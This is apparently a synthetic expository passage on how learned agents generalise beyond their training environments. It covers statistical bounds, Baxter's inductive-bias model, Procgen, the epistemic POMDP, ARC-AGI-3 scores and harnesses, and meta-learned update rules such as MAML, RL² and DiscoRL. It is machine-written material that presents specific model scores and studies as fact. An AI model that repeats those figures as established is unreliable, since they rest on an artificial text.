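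That estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose a maze has ten keys and three chests, and the agent earns a point for each chest it opens. If it spends its time collecting keys and has never opened more than one chest, its best score so far and its current score are both 1, so the estimated regret is 0, although the true regret is 2. The adversary therefore discards this level, which would have corrected the agent. In the experiments with keys and chests, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than random sampling.

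Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward is correct in the rare levels, but acknowledge that it may be wrong there. An adversary could then spend much of the training on levels where the agent is rewarded for the wrong behaviour. The researchers hope that adversaries will get better at finding rare failures as AI systems become more capable. Their mazes were simple enough for an algorithm to calculate the best attainable score. Nobody can yet calculate that score for an agent making tea in an unfamiliar kitchen, so an adversary there would have to rely on estimates like the one that failed.

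## From a finite set of training environments to unseen ones

Even engineers who agree on the distribution and on using the mean cannot test a program in every kitchen the distribution covers. They have to draw a sample of kitchens, run each candidate program in each one, and ship the program with the highest average performance. The robot then goes to a kitchen that was probably not in the sample.

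If that kitchen is another draw from the same distribution, we can use statistics to bound how far the sample average is likely to be from the true average. If it comes from a different distribution, such as a ship's galley when all the training kitchens were in houses, the sample average guarantees nothing about performance there unless we assume something about what galleys and house kitchens have in common.

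### What 500 kitchens guarantee

Let scores lie between 0 and 1, and let the engineers draw N kitchens independently from P(w). Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, applies to any program they chose before drawing the sample. The chance that its sample average is more than ε away from its true average is at most $2e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}$. With K candidate programs, the chance that this happens to at least one of them is at most K times as large. Setting that limit equal to d and solving for ε gives

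$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/d)}{2N}}$$

So with probability at least 1 − d, every program's sample average is within ε of its true average. For 1,000 candidates, 500 kitchens and d = 0.05, ε is about 0.10. The program with the highest sample average then has a true average at most 2ε, or about 0.21, below that of the best candidate, because the engineers may have overrated the first program by up to ε and underrated the second by up to ε.

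Halving the gap takes four times as many kitchens. The number of kitchens in the world doesn't appear in the formula, so 500 are as good a sample of a billion homes as of a million. But extra time in the same kitchens can't replace new ones. N would still be 500 after a million simulated lifetimes in those kitchens, even though the engineers would know almost exactly how well a program does there.

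The guarantee covers only average performance. If one home in a thousand has an unusual kind of kitchen, a sample of 500 homes has a 61% chance of including none of them, and a program that fails in those kitchens lowers that average too little for the engineers to notice.

If the robots go to homes from a different distribution, the error again increases by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions, so with a distance of 0.05, an error of 0.10 can rise to at most 0.15. If the distributions have no environments in common, the distance is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. Programs that tied in training can then behave quite differently, as the switching and tallying programs did.

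Exact Bayesian methods also do worse outside the distribution they assume. Genewein and colleagues used two exact algorithms for coins whose bias changes at hidden points. One assumes that the bias changes at the midpoint of a sequence with probability one half, and applies the same rule recursively to each resulting half. The other averages over every possible set of change points. The second algorithm did well but not optimally on sequences generated by the rule the first one assumes.

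### Programs long enough to memorise

The bound weakens as the engineers consider more programs. There are 2^1,000,000 programs that are a million bits long, and guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.10 for all of them at once requires about 35 million kitchens. With only 500 kitchens, even the 10,000-bit programs have a bound of 2.6, which is useless because scores lie between 0 and 1.

Some of those programs are little more than lists of where the tea is in each training kitchen. If it takes 20 bits to recognise a kitchen and record where its tea is, a list of all 500 fits in 10,000 bits. A program with that list would have a perfect sample average but might fail in every other kitchen.

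Neural networks can store much longer lists, yet trained networks often do well in new environments. The bound is loose for them because it has to cover every setting of the weights, including those that amount to lists. Training reaches only some of these settings, and its inductive bias may favour the ones that generalise.

One refinement uses the length of each program's description instead of the number of programs. The engineers must fix the code for these descriptions before they draw the sample. For a program with a 1,000-bit description, they then need only about 35,000 kitchens for a gap of 0.10, no matter how many longer programs they considered. To apply this to a large network, they would have to find a short description of it.

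It is usually easier to hold back some kitchens and test the finished program there. With 500 new kitchens, the gap is about 0.06 whatever the size of the network, because K is now 1. If the engineers revise the program after seeing the result and retest it in the same kitchens, they are again choosing between candidates, and the guarantee for one program no longer applies.

### Learning what to assume

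Engineers who want a robot to learn on the job also need to know whether a learner trained on some tasks will learn well on others. *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2000) studies this question for learners that predict from examples. Such a learner chooses from a set of rules called its hypothesis space, which should be large enough to contain a good rule but small enough that the learner can find one without too many examples. People usually choose this space by hand, and Baxter asks when a learner could choose it from experience with related tasks.

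In his model, a distribution Q over tasks plays the part of P(w). The learner receives m examples from each of n tasks drawn from Q, and looks for a hypothesis space $\mathcal{H}$ with a low value of

$$\text{er}_Q(\mathcal{H}) = \mathbb{E}_{P \sim Q}\Big[\inf_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \text{er}_P(h)\Big]$$

$\text{er}_P(h)$ is the expected loss of rule h on task P. The formula averages, over tasks, the lowest loss any rule in the space can achieve on each task. Baxter proved that a space which does well on enough training tasks, with enough examples of each, will probably contain good rules for new tasks from Q. The learner still needs examples of the new task to find the right rule, but fewer than if it had to consider every space in the family.

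Training on several tasks also reduces the number of examples needed from each. Suppose the tasks share a set of useful features, such as the strokes that make up written characters. If a measures how many examples a task needs once the learner has the right features, and b measures the complexity of the possible features, then each of n tasks needs about a + b/n examples. With a = 20 and b = 1,000, and ignoring constant factors, a single task needs 1,020 examples, ten tasks need 120 each, and a hundred need 30 each. In an experiment that Baxter describes, he and Bartlett trained a measure of distance between images on 400 Japanese characters, then used it successfully to learn 2,600 others.

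His exact bounds are much looser than this suggests. For a family with the equivalent of 1,000 distinct hypothesis spaces, guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.10 with 95% confidence takes about 307,000 tasks. He also points out that a low average loss still allows very bad results on some tasks, although it limits how common they can be. If the average loss is 0.05, at most one task in ten can have a loss of 0.5 or more.

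### How many environments are enough in practice

In 2020, Karl Cobbe and colleagues measured how the number of training environments affects performance on new ones. They built Procgen, a set of 16 video games with randomly generated levels, then trained agents on different numbers of levels and tested them on new levels from the same generator. In almost every game, agents trained on few levels overfitted strongly, doing much better on those levels than on new ones. Closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels, which is still far fewer than a bound that counts every possible network would require.

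A learner trained on too few environments can learn to recognise those environments instead of learning about new ones. Suppose every coin in training lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time, with equal numbers of each. A Bayesian who has learned this distribution is then given a fair coin, which lands heads 51 times and tails 49 times. She puts the odds that it is an 80% coin at 16 to 1, so she gives the next toss a 76% chance of heads. Someone who began by treating every bias as equally likely would say 51%.

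Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) found both kinds of behaviour in transformers in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Each task was a hidden set of regression coefficients, and the transformer had to make predictions from examples in its prompt. The researchers trained transformers on different finite numbers of tasks drawn from a continuous distribution. Below a threshold number of tasks, the transformers behaved like a Bayesian estimator whose prior contained only the training tasks, and failed on new ones. Above it, they behaved much more like ridge regression, which is optimal for the continuous distribution.

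The title calls this "non-Bayesian" because the best predictor for a finite set of training tasks uses exactly those tasks as its prior, however many there are. With enough training tasks, the transformers stopped approximating that predictor, which made them better at unseen tasks. Training had therefore not fully optimised its objective, and this was an advantage on the distribution the researchers cared about.

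### Uncertainty that does not show up in training

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, argue that an agent with limited training needs a different kind of policy for new environments, even when they come from the same distribution. They imagine a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can look through the window of every enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map that always shows where the otters are. With practice, the robot can read the maps of all its training zoos perfectly, so using the map gets the higher training score. But if it misreads more than 5% of new maps, looking through the windows would work better in new zoos.

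The map contains everything the robot needs to find the otters, but the robot is uncertain how to read it, because many reading rules fit the maps it trained on. Ghosh and colleagues model this uncertainty as a partially observable problem, the epistemic POMDP. They start with a prior over these rules and update it on the training data. Each episode begins by drawing a rule at random from the updated distribution, and the robot doesn't see which one. If the prior is right, a policy's expected score in this problem equals its expected score after deployment.

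This extends the earlier argument about Bayes-optimal policies by treating the training data as the first part of the agent's history. As a result, the best action may be second best under every rule the agent considers possible. Looking through the windows is best only because the robot doesn't know which rule for reading the maps is correct. If it knew, it would always use the maps, whichever rule that was.

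Ghosh and colleagues demonstrated the problem with pictures of clothing. An agent had to name the item in each picture, losing a point for each wrong answer and guessing again until it was right. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm produced an agent that always gave the same answer to the same picture, so when its first guess about a new picture was wrong, it kept repeating that guess. Two modified agents did better on new pictures. One guessed at random after a first mistake, and the other tried the remaining labels in order of probability.

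Suppose the picture is a shirt with probability 0.64 and a coat with probability 0.36, and the agent guesses until it is right, up to 20 times. If it always answers "shirt", it makes 7.2 mistakes on average. If it answers "shirt" first and switches to "coat" after a failure, the average falls to 0.36. An agent that can't remember its last guess should choose at random, with probabilities proportional to the square roots of 0.64 and 0.36. It then answers "shirt" with probability 4/7 and makes about 0.96 mistakes on average.

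All of these agents can score perfectly in training, where they have learned every label and never need a second guess. Their expected scores on new pictures differ, so the objective ranks them, unlike the lever programs, which tied over the whole distribution. But the engineers can't see this difference in the training scores.

A robot should walk straight through a maze that resembles its training mazes and explore more when it is unsure of the way. The right amount of randomness therefore depends on its uncertainty, and adding randomness to every decision is not a reliable remedy. Ghosh and colleagues approximated this behaviour with LEEP, a method that trains four policies on different random resamples of the training levels. Each resample leaves out about 37% of the levels, so the policies tend to disagree where the training data are thin. LEEP penalises disagreement during training,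 then combines the policies by taking the highest probability that any of them gives to each action and rescaling the results to sum to one.

On four Procgen games with 200 training levels each, LEEP beat the standard algorithm, PPO, on new levels of three games and matched it on the fourth. With only 50 levels of the Maze game, PPO's score on new mazes fell during training to below that of the untrained network, while LEEP avoided this decline. A similar method for learning several tasks at once sped up training but did not improve results on new levels. LEEP is a crude approximation, as Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge, because four policies can represent only a small part of what the agent doesn't know.

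### New games instead of new levels

A new Procgen level has the same rules as the training levels. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, instead tests agents on rules they haven't seen before, using 135 turn-based games with several levels each. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) reports that the agent sees coloured grids of 64 by 64 cells and a list of available actions. The agent is not told what the objects are, what the actions do or how to complete a level.

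The score depends on how many actions the agent takes compared with people playing for the first time. *Schema* (2026) gives the formula. Level l has weight l, and an agent that needs a actions where the human baseline is h earns (h/a)² times that weight, with the multiplier capped at 1.15. The total for a game can't exceed the completed levels' share of the weight. In a game with six levels, an agent that completes only the first three, as efficiently as the baseline, scores 6/21, or 29%. If it takes twice as many actions, it scores 7%. Exploration therefore lowers the score, much as trial pulls did for the agent discussed earlier.

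A score of 100% on ARC-AGI-3 is well above ordinary human performance. At launch, the baseline was the performance of the second-best of ten first-time players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. OpenAI later estimated that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

Only 25 of the games are public. ARC Prize keeps 55 semi-private games for its own tests and 55 private ones for a competition. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that for the two earlier versions of the benchmark, the organisation reported top scores only on held-out tasks, to reduce overfitting and contamination.

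Scores rose quickly. The best model at launch scored 0.37% as first reported, and 0.50% in the Foundation's revised figures from April. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. In September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that connects a model to a task. It presents observations to the model, stores what the model has done and passes on its actions.

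Fifty-five games are a small sample. If they were drawn independently from a larger population of games, the formula above would give a gap of 0.18 for a single agent, so a score of 62.7% would be consistent with a true average anywhere from 44% to 81%. The rise from 0.50% is too large to be sampling error. But people designed these games, and no one has specified the population they represent, so we can't say which other environments the average applies to.

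Keeping the games secret prevents developers from training on those games, but not on similar ones. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public and could have targeted the skills the format requires. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8. It stated the hidden rules of one puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on data from the genre, though results on Witness don't show what data Anthropic used, and one game is weak evidence.

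Training on similar games would make sense if the agent's job were to play such games, because it brings the training distribution closer to the one the agent would face. It would also make the benchmark a weaker test of how the agent performs outside its training distribution. ARC Prize reports that Astra described the games as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track their state. That suggests Astra worked out how each game behaved, but practice on similar games could have taught it to do this.

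### Which program gets the score

About five weeks before ARC Prize published Astra's scores, OpenAI explained why its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done so badly. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders write that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes, so it had a record of what it had done, but it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

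ARC Prize's two harnesses for Astra differ in a similar way. The Standard harness carries forward notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves its reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize ran both at several levels of reasoning effort, which control how much the model thinks before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
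|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the Standard harness, more thinking raised the score by 24 points and nearly halved the cost, because Astra finished the games in fewer actions. With the adapter, more thinking made almost no difference. Much of the extra thinking seems to have made up for reasoning the agent had lost. Where both harnesses solved a game at the same effort, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens and was about 3.7 times faster, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

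TNW is right that a fair comparison between Sol and Astra is 7.8% against 62.7%, since many reports had compared Sol's score in the Standard harness with Astra's in the adapter. But its headline is overstated. Sol had similar memory settings in OpenAI's own test and still reached only 38.3% on the public games, so Astra's 99.9% can't be due to the harness alone.

The harness determines how much of the agent's history can affect its next action, so the program in the factory's objective is the model and its harness together. Astra's two scores are therefore for two different programs that share a model. Similarly, the two-lever agent scored 85 on a machine with no memory and 99.7 with one extra bit. A designer should care most about the score of the combination that will be deployed.

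We could instead count the harness as part of the environment, because it determines what the model observes. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) does this in its own tests, treating a change to the game's description or the removal of its images as a different environment specification. Either choice works, but a comparison between models has to hold the harness fixed or report it as one of the differences.

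Harnesses can also contain knowledge about the games themselves. The Decoder reported at launch that Opus 4.6, using a hand-made harness, scored 97.1% on a game the engineers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. ARC Prize deliberately built as much human intelligence as it could into one harness on the *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, and that harness scored 95.3% on the public games. As with Kaelbling's hallway robot, people had done much of the learning. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet made a similar distinction. He ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepted general settings available to every customer, as long as testers report the settings and the cost.

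The competition imposes much tighter limits. Its agents have nine hours to play undisclosed games in a sandbox with no network access, so they can't call a model like Astra over the internet. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) lists an official score of 16.53 under these conditions. Astra's 99.9% came from different games and different machines, so the gap between the two scores doesn't measure the effect of the limits. A designer whose robot has to work offline would still need a program that can run under limits like these.

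## Finding the program: engineering, meta-learning and automated discovery

Testing candidate programs in 500 kitchens helps only if at least one candidate is good. Nobody can score every program that fits a household robot's computer, so engineers have to write a good one or set up a process that finds one. Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez place the options on a spectrum from pure design, in which people write the program from what they know about the world, to pure evolution, in which a general-purpose algorithm finds it in simulation.

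The expected-performance objective scores only how well a program performs after delivery. When designers decide how much to engineer by hand and how much to automate, they also consider the engineers' work and the computation needed to find and run the program. A designer might reasonably accept a slightly lower score to save a year of engineering.

### Modules that a robot can recombine

Pure design has worked for space missions and nuclear reactors, where the input signals are fairly simple and the programmers understand the possible situations in detail. It doesn't work for kitchens, because nobody knows how to write rules for interpreting a camera image. Learned policies do better than heavily engineered ones at walking and at handling objects with robot fingers, and they run quickly. But Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez wrote in 2025 that such methods had not produced broad competence outside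 games, and that few let a robot acquire new abilities after delivery.

They attribute the difficulty to the number of ways problems can combine. To put a box of sugar in the pantry, a robot may have to rearrange a shelf, clear a path to the door, and avoid putting the box down where the door will open. A policy that maps observations directly to actions must in effect have solved all such problems in the factory.

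They propose dividing the program into modules that engineers can build or train separately. Suppose a robot has to judge from 20 yes-or-no facts whether a tray is safe to carry. A table covering every combination needs 1,048,576 entries. If the facts fall into four groups of five, and a single yes or no can sum up each group, the robot needs four tables of 32 entries and one of 16 to combine the results, or 144 entries in all.

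The saving depends on dividing the problem correctly. Suppose lids and pots come in four sizes, and a lid fits only a pot of the same size. If one module processes the lid, another processes the pot, and each can output only yes or no, the robot will get some cases wrong no matter how much data it trains on.

Modules are more useful if the robot can combine them in new ways. Ten skills, such as grasping and placing, can form a million different six-step sequences. The engineers train the ten skills, and the robot looks for a suitable sequence when it gets a task. This planning takes time. Checking all million sequences at a thousandth of a second each would take almost 17 minutes, though a good planner would check far fewer. Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez suggest storing the solutions to common problems. They also expect a modular robot to learn new skills on the job without forgetting old ones,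 as a single network that has to store everything can.

### The case for leaving it to computation

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued against building human knowledge into AI systems in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers had tried to program their own understanding of the problem, but general methods that could use more computation eventually outperformed these systems. Sutton accepted that built-in knowledge helps at first, but he argued that systems designed around it tend to stop improving and become harder to scale up, while computation keeps getting cheaper.

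Sutton specifically warned against building in simple ideas about space, objects and other agents. Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez want to build in these ideas, citing evidence that people and many animals are born with ways of reasoning about them. The two sides are closer on planning, since Sutton named search and learning as the two methods that keep improving with computation, and a robot that plans at run time is searching. They disagree mainly about whether people should choose the parts that the search combines.

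Sutton's examples favour his side because they come from fields where data is plentiful. The rules of chess fit on a page, so a computer can play millions of games against itself, and speech researchers had large collections of recordings. No one can simulate the world's kitchens as well as a computer can simulate chess. Engineers building robots for kitchens may have to rely on what they already know, because they can't generate enough experience to replace it. If simulators improve, this argument for design will weaken.

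Jeff Clune went further than Sutton in *AI-GAs*, also from 2019. He proposed that researchers automate the design of network architectures, the design of learning algorithms, and the creation of training environments. Engineers who work by hand have to discover every component of general intelligence and then make them all work together. Evolution produced human beings without such engineers, which proves that a search can succeed, but no one knows how much computation it would take to reproduce what evolution did. The intractability results of Rich and colleagues also rule out a search method that is both fast and certain to work in every case.

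Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez object that supposedly general methods still contain much human design. People choose the inputs and outputs, the rewards, the learning algorithm and the training environments. Clune would reply that computers should learn these too. Meta-learning researchers have been trying to do this one part at a time.

### What the outer loop learns

Each family of meta-learning methods divides the work differently between the outer loop in the factory and the inner loop in a single environment.

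In RL², short for "fast reinforcement learning via slow reinforcement learning", the outer loop sets the weights of a recurrent network, and the inner loop changes only its internal state. The network that Wang and colleagues trained on pairs of levers worked this way. The training objective, like the factory's, counts all the reward the network collects over its lifetime. Ideally, training produces an approximately Bayes-optimal learner.

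Developers can train language agents similarly by adding up reward over several attempts at a task. The earlier lever example shows the effect if each pull stands for a whole attempt. The known lever K pays 55% of the time, and the unknown lever U pays half the time on average. An agent trained to do well on each attempt separately will choose K, but one trained on the total over two attempts will try U first, because the result helps it choose on the second. LaMer, a method from December 2025, trains language agents to explore across attempts in this way. The number of attempts that training adds together acts as the agent's lifetime, so an agent trained over two attempts may explore too little if it later gets twenty.

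A learned initialisation leaves more of the learning to a standard algorithm. The best-known method is MAML, which Chelsea Finn and colleagues introduced in 2017. Its outer loop looks for starting weights θ from which one or a few ordinary gradient steps work well:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\big[L_{\text{task}}(\theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L_{\text{task}}(\theta))\big]$$

Here L is the loss on a task and α is the step size. Suppose there are two equally likely tasks, a single weight θ, and a step size of 1. The loss is θ²/2 on the first task and (θ − 10)²/20 on the second. One gradient step solves the first task from any starting point, but on the second it covers only a tenth of the distance to 10. The best starting point is therefore 10, although its loss on the first task is 50 before the step. Without learning, the best weight would be about 0.91.

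The formula leaves out that loss of 50 because it measures performance only after the step. The factory's objective would include the loss if the robot had to act with its starting weights.

A third approach is to learn the update rule itself. Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, set a problem that we can write in the notation of the factory's objective as

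$$\max_{\eta} \sum_{w} P(w)\, \mathbb{E}_{\theta_0}\big[G(\eta, \theta_0, w)\big]$$

The outer loop adjusts η, the parameters of the update rule. P(w) is again the probability of environment w, and each new agent starts with random weights θ₀. G is the agent's expected return at the end of its lifetime, after the rule has changed its weights many times. As with MAML, mistakes made along the way don't count in this formula. In practice, Oh and colleagues assessed the rule after short runs of updates throughout an agent's life because of memory limits, so earlier performance did have some influence.

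Their rule is a recurrent network that reads the agent's recent experience backwards and returns two targets, $\hat{\pi}$ and $\hat{y}$. The agent then changes its weights in the direction

$$\Delta\theta \propto \mathbb{E}\big[\hat{\pi}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big] - c\, \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta D(y, \hat{y})\big]$$

The first term makes the chosen action more likely if $\hat{\pi}$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. For example, suppose an agent has a single weight, θ, and pulls lever A with probability $1/(1 + e^{-\theta})$. θ starts at 0, so the probability is 50%. If the agent pulls A, the rule returns $\hat{\pi} = 2$ and the step size is 0.5, then θ rises to 0.5 and the probability of A rises to 62%. In older algorithms, engineers wrote a formula to calculate this number, for instance by adding up later rewards.

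The second term moves the agent's predictions y towards the target $\hat{y}$ by reducing D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, and the constant c sets how strongly it does so. The researchers gave each agent 30 prediction outputs without specifying what it should predict. As the rule was trained, these outputs came to represent future reward, much like the value functions that people had designed. When the researchers supplied a conventional value function instead, the learned rule did much worse on the training environments.

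The rule's inputs are rewards, the probability of the chosen action, the agent's predictions, and details such as whether an episode has ended. Because they don't include the agent's observations or which action it took, the same rule can train an agent with different sensors or controls. Oh and colleagues trained the rule only on small grid worlds and simple chains of decisions, but agents could also use it to learn to play a number of Atari games.

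| Method | What the outer loop learns | What the inner loop changes | What people specify |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL² | Weights of a recurrent network | The network's internal state | The network's architecture |
| MAML | Starting weights | All the weights | The gradient update |
| Learned update rule | The targets for each update | All the weights of a new agent | The rule's inputs and the form of the update |

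### Two familiar environments and a new one

Early experiments suggested that a more restricted learner could transfer better. *Improving Generalization in Meta Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Objectives* (Kirsch, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2019) introduced MetaGenRL, which learns the objective an agent uses to improve its policy. A separate network, the critic, estimates how much a small change in that objective would improve the agent. The learned objective has about 15,000 parameters, compared with 384,000 for the policy and critic. The objective also can't set the agent's weights directly, which makes it harder to memorise a solution to the training environments.

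They compared MetaGenRL with RL² on three simulated control problems: landing a spacecraft (Lunar), running with a two-legged body (Cheetah) and hopping on one leg (Hopper). The table also includes two human-designed algorithms. Higher scores are better.

| Method and training environments | Lunar | Cheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL², Lunar and Cheetah | 283 | 2,218 | 5 |
| MetaGenRL, Lunar and Cheetah | 258 | 2,552 | 2,363 |
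| RL², Cheetah and Hopper | −479 | 5,180 | 289 |
| MetaGenRL, Cheetah and Hopper | 18 | 2,185 | 2,439 |
| PPO | 187 | 1,455 | 1,894 |
| DDPG/TD3 | 288 | 8,315 | 2,718 |

RL² mastered Lunar when it trained there but failed completely on Hopper, which it had not trained on. MetaGenRL had not trained on Hopper either, but it beat PPO there. Kirsch and colleagues conclude that RL² had overfitted to its training environments. The Lunar results support this, since RL² scored 283 when it had trained on Lunar and −479 when it had not. The evidence from Hopper is weaker, because RL² scored only 289 there even after training on it.

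MetaGenRL's transfer also had limits. After training on two walking bodies, Cheetah and Hopper, it scored 18 on the spacecraft task, Lunar, far below PPO. With two more walking bodies added to its training, its Lunar score fell to −148. The rule that did well on Hopper without training on it had trained on both walking and spacecraft problems.

RL² gives the designer an agent that adapts through its internal state and can perform well almost at once in an environment like those it trained on, whereas MetaGenRL gives the designer a rule for training new agents. Each new agent starts with random weights and needs up to a million interactions. These would take a robot that acts ten times a second about 28 hours, and it would fall over for much of that time. The transfer results therefore favour MetaGenRL for use in the factory, where the falls can happen in simulation, but they don't make it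 a better way for a delivered robot to learn.

### Rules discovered from games

Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) applied the idea of learned update rules on a much larger scale in DiscoRL, which they describe in *disco rl*, the project page for their *Nature* article. A large population of agents learned in different environments, all using the same initially random rule, and the outer loop adjusted the rule to improve the agents' performance. As in the 2020 work, the agents made predictions whose meaning nobody had specified. This time the predictions captured features of upcoming events, such as large rewards and how random the agent's own future choices would be.

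The team first learned a rule called Disco57 from 57 Atari games, then tested it on two other sets of environments, ProcGen and DMLab-30. They added those environments to the training set to produce Disco103, and tested both rules on three further games, Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. They report that the rules matched or beat the best existing algorithms on several benchmarks, and that discovery improved as the environments became more numerous, varied and complex.

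These results support Sutton's and Clune's expectation that computation can replace part of the design that experts used to write by hand. People still supplied the environments and rewards, the form of the agent's update and the method that trained the rule. The Disco rules, like MetaGenRL, are tools for training new agents. During discovery, each agent's lifetime lasted between 20 million and 200 million steps, while a robot acting ten times a second continuously takes only about 6 million steps in a week.

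Discovery also took a lot of computation. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) reports that discovering Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 specialised processor cores. Disco57 reached its best reported form after about 600 million steps in each Atari game, or roughly 34.2 billion in total. That much computation makes sense if many engineers reuse the rule, because it has to be discovered only once.

### Generating the environments as well

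Human-designed games are in limited supply, so Gaspard asked whether random neural networks could provide the training environments instead. This is the third part of Clune's programme, on a small budget. In each of Gaspard's games, the state is a list of 32 numbers, and a randomly weighted network determines how the agent's four actions change it. An episode lasts 128 steps. The reward has two equal parts:

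$$r_t = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}\{a_t \neq \pi_{\text{anchor}}(s_t)\} + \tfrac{1}{2} f(s_{t+1})$$

The first part subtracts half a point whenever the agent's action differs from that of a fixed random strategy. The second adds between −0.5 and 0.5, depending on the next state. Gaspard kept only games in which a standard algorithm, Double DQN, learned to beat constant actions and simple repeating patterns. He then used DiscoRL's procedure to train a new rule on 16 of these games.

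The whole process used 224.8 million steps, about 1/150 of the figure for Disco57. He then froze the rule and used it to train fresh agents for 4 million steps each. On four generated games that he had held back, they closed 96% of the gap between random play and DQN, a standard human-designed algorithm. On six games made by people, they did much worse:

| Game | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN | Share of the gap closed by GREMLIN |
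|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 | 65% |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 | 62% |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 | 49% |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 | 37% |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 | 27% |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 | 19% |

The last column shows GREMLIN's progress from the untrained rule's score towards DQN's. GREMLIN scored below DQN on every game but always above the untrained rule, so training on generated environments did help it learn in others. Some results were unreliable in ways the averages don't show. On Space Invaders, three of its five agents scored between 271 and 284, while the other two scored 19 and 34.

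We can't tell from this experiment whether the shortfall came from the environments or from too little training. Gaspard did only one discovery run. His games give feedback at every step and always last 128 steps, whereas in Acrobot an agent has to build up momentum over many moves before it can reach the goal. If the games never present that problem, more training on them may not help. The selection of games may also have favoured DQN, because a game was included only if an algorithm closely related to DQN could learn it.

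Breakout was among the Atari games used to discover Disco103, yet here its agents scored 1.6 on that game, barely above the 1.4 of an untrained rule. Gaspard's agents were small networks that read the game's memory instead of its images, and they had far less experience than the agents in DiscoRL's own experiments. A learned update rule's training distribution includes the agent and its lifetime as well as the game, so the rule can fail in a familiar game when those change.

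### Searching through readable programs

The rules behind DiscoRL and GREMLIN are neural networks, which makes them hard to inspect. A learning algorithm written as code or a formula is easier to debug and explain. Google Research's *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* searched for such programs by repeatedly making random changes to a population of about 300, seeded with human-designed algorithms such as DQN. Good algorithms appeared after 20,000 to 50,000 changes.

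A language model can propose sensible changes to a program, so a search may need to test only dozens of programs instead of thousands. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares this approach with training a neural network and with copying a trained network into a second network or a formula. It applies these methods to several parts of a reinforcement learning algorithm and tests the results in familiar and unfamiliar environments.

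For one part, a function that discourages large policy changes, the language model's proposals did worst in the training environments and best in new ones. This didn't surprise Goldie and colleagues, because the proposals stayed close to PPO, the human-designed algorithm the model had started from. In another test, the model started from Adam, a standard method for adjusting a network's weights, and its best program was almost the same as Adam. In new environments, that program again beat the trained network, which had overfitted.

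In both tests, much of the ability to generalise seems to have come from the human-designed starting point. Researchers had already tried PPO and Adam on a wide range of problems, and the new programs benefited from that experience by staying close to those algorithms. This is evidence for building in knowledge, though the knowledge here is about learning rather than about objects or kitchens.

The language model failed badly at designing an optimiser with 20 inputs, many of them unusual. Training a neural network worked better there. The comparison is limited because the researchers learned each algorithm only once, due to the cost. They also tuned settings such as the learning rate for the language model's programs in each test environment, which engineers can't do for a kitchen they have never seen.

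Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *RLDiscover*, used a language model to rewrite five parts of existing algorithms. They score a program **m** by

$$F(\mathbf{m}) = \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[R_e(\text{Train}(\mathcal{A}(\mathbf{m}), e, s))\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{A}(\mathbf{m})$ is the complete algorithm, s is the random seed, and $R_e$ is the trained agent's score in environment e. The average is over seeds, with the environment fixed. In the factory's terms, P(w) puts all its probability on one world, so the search itself doesn't reward a program for working in other worlds.

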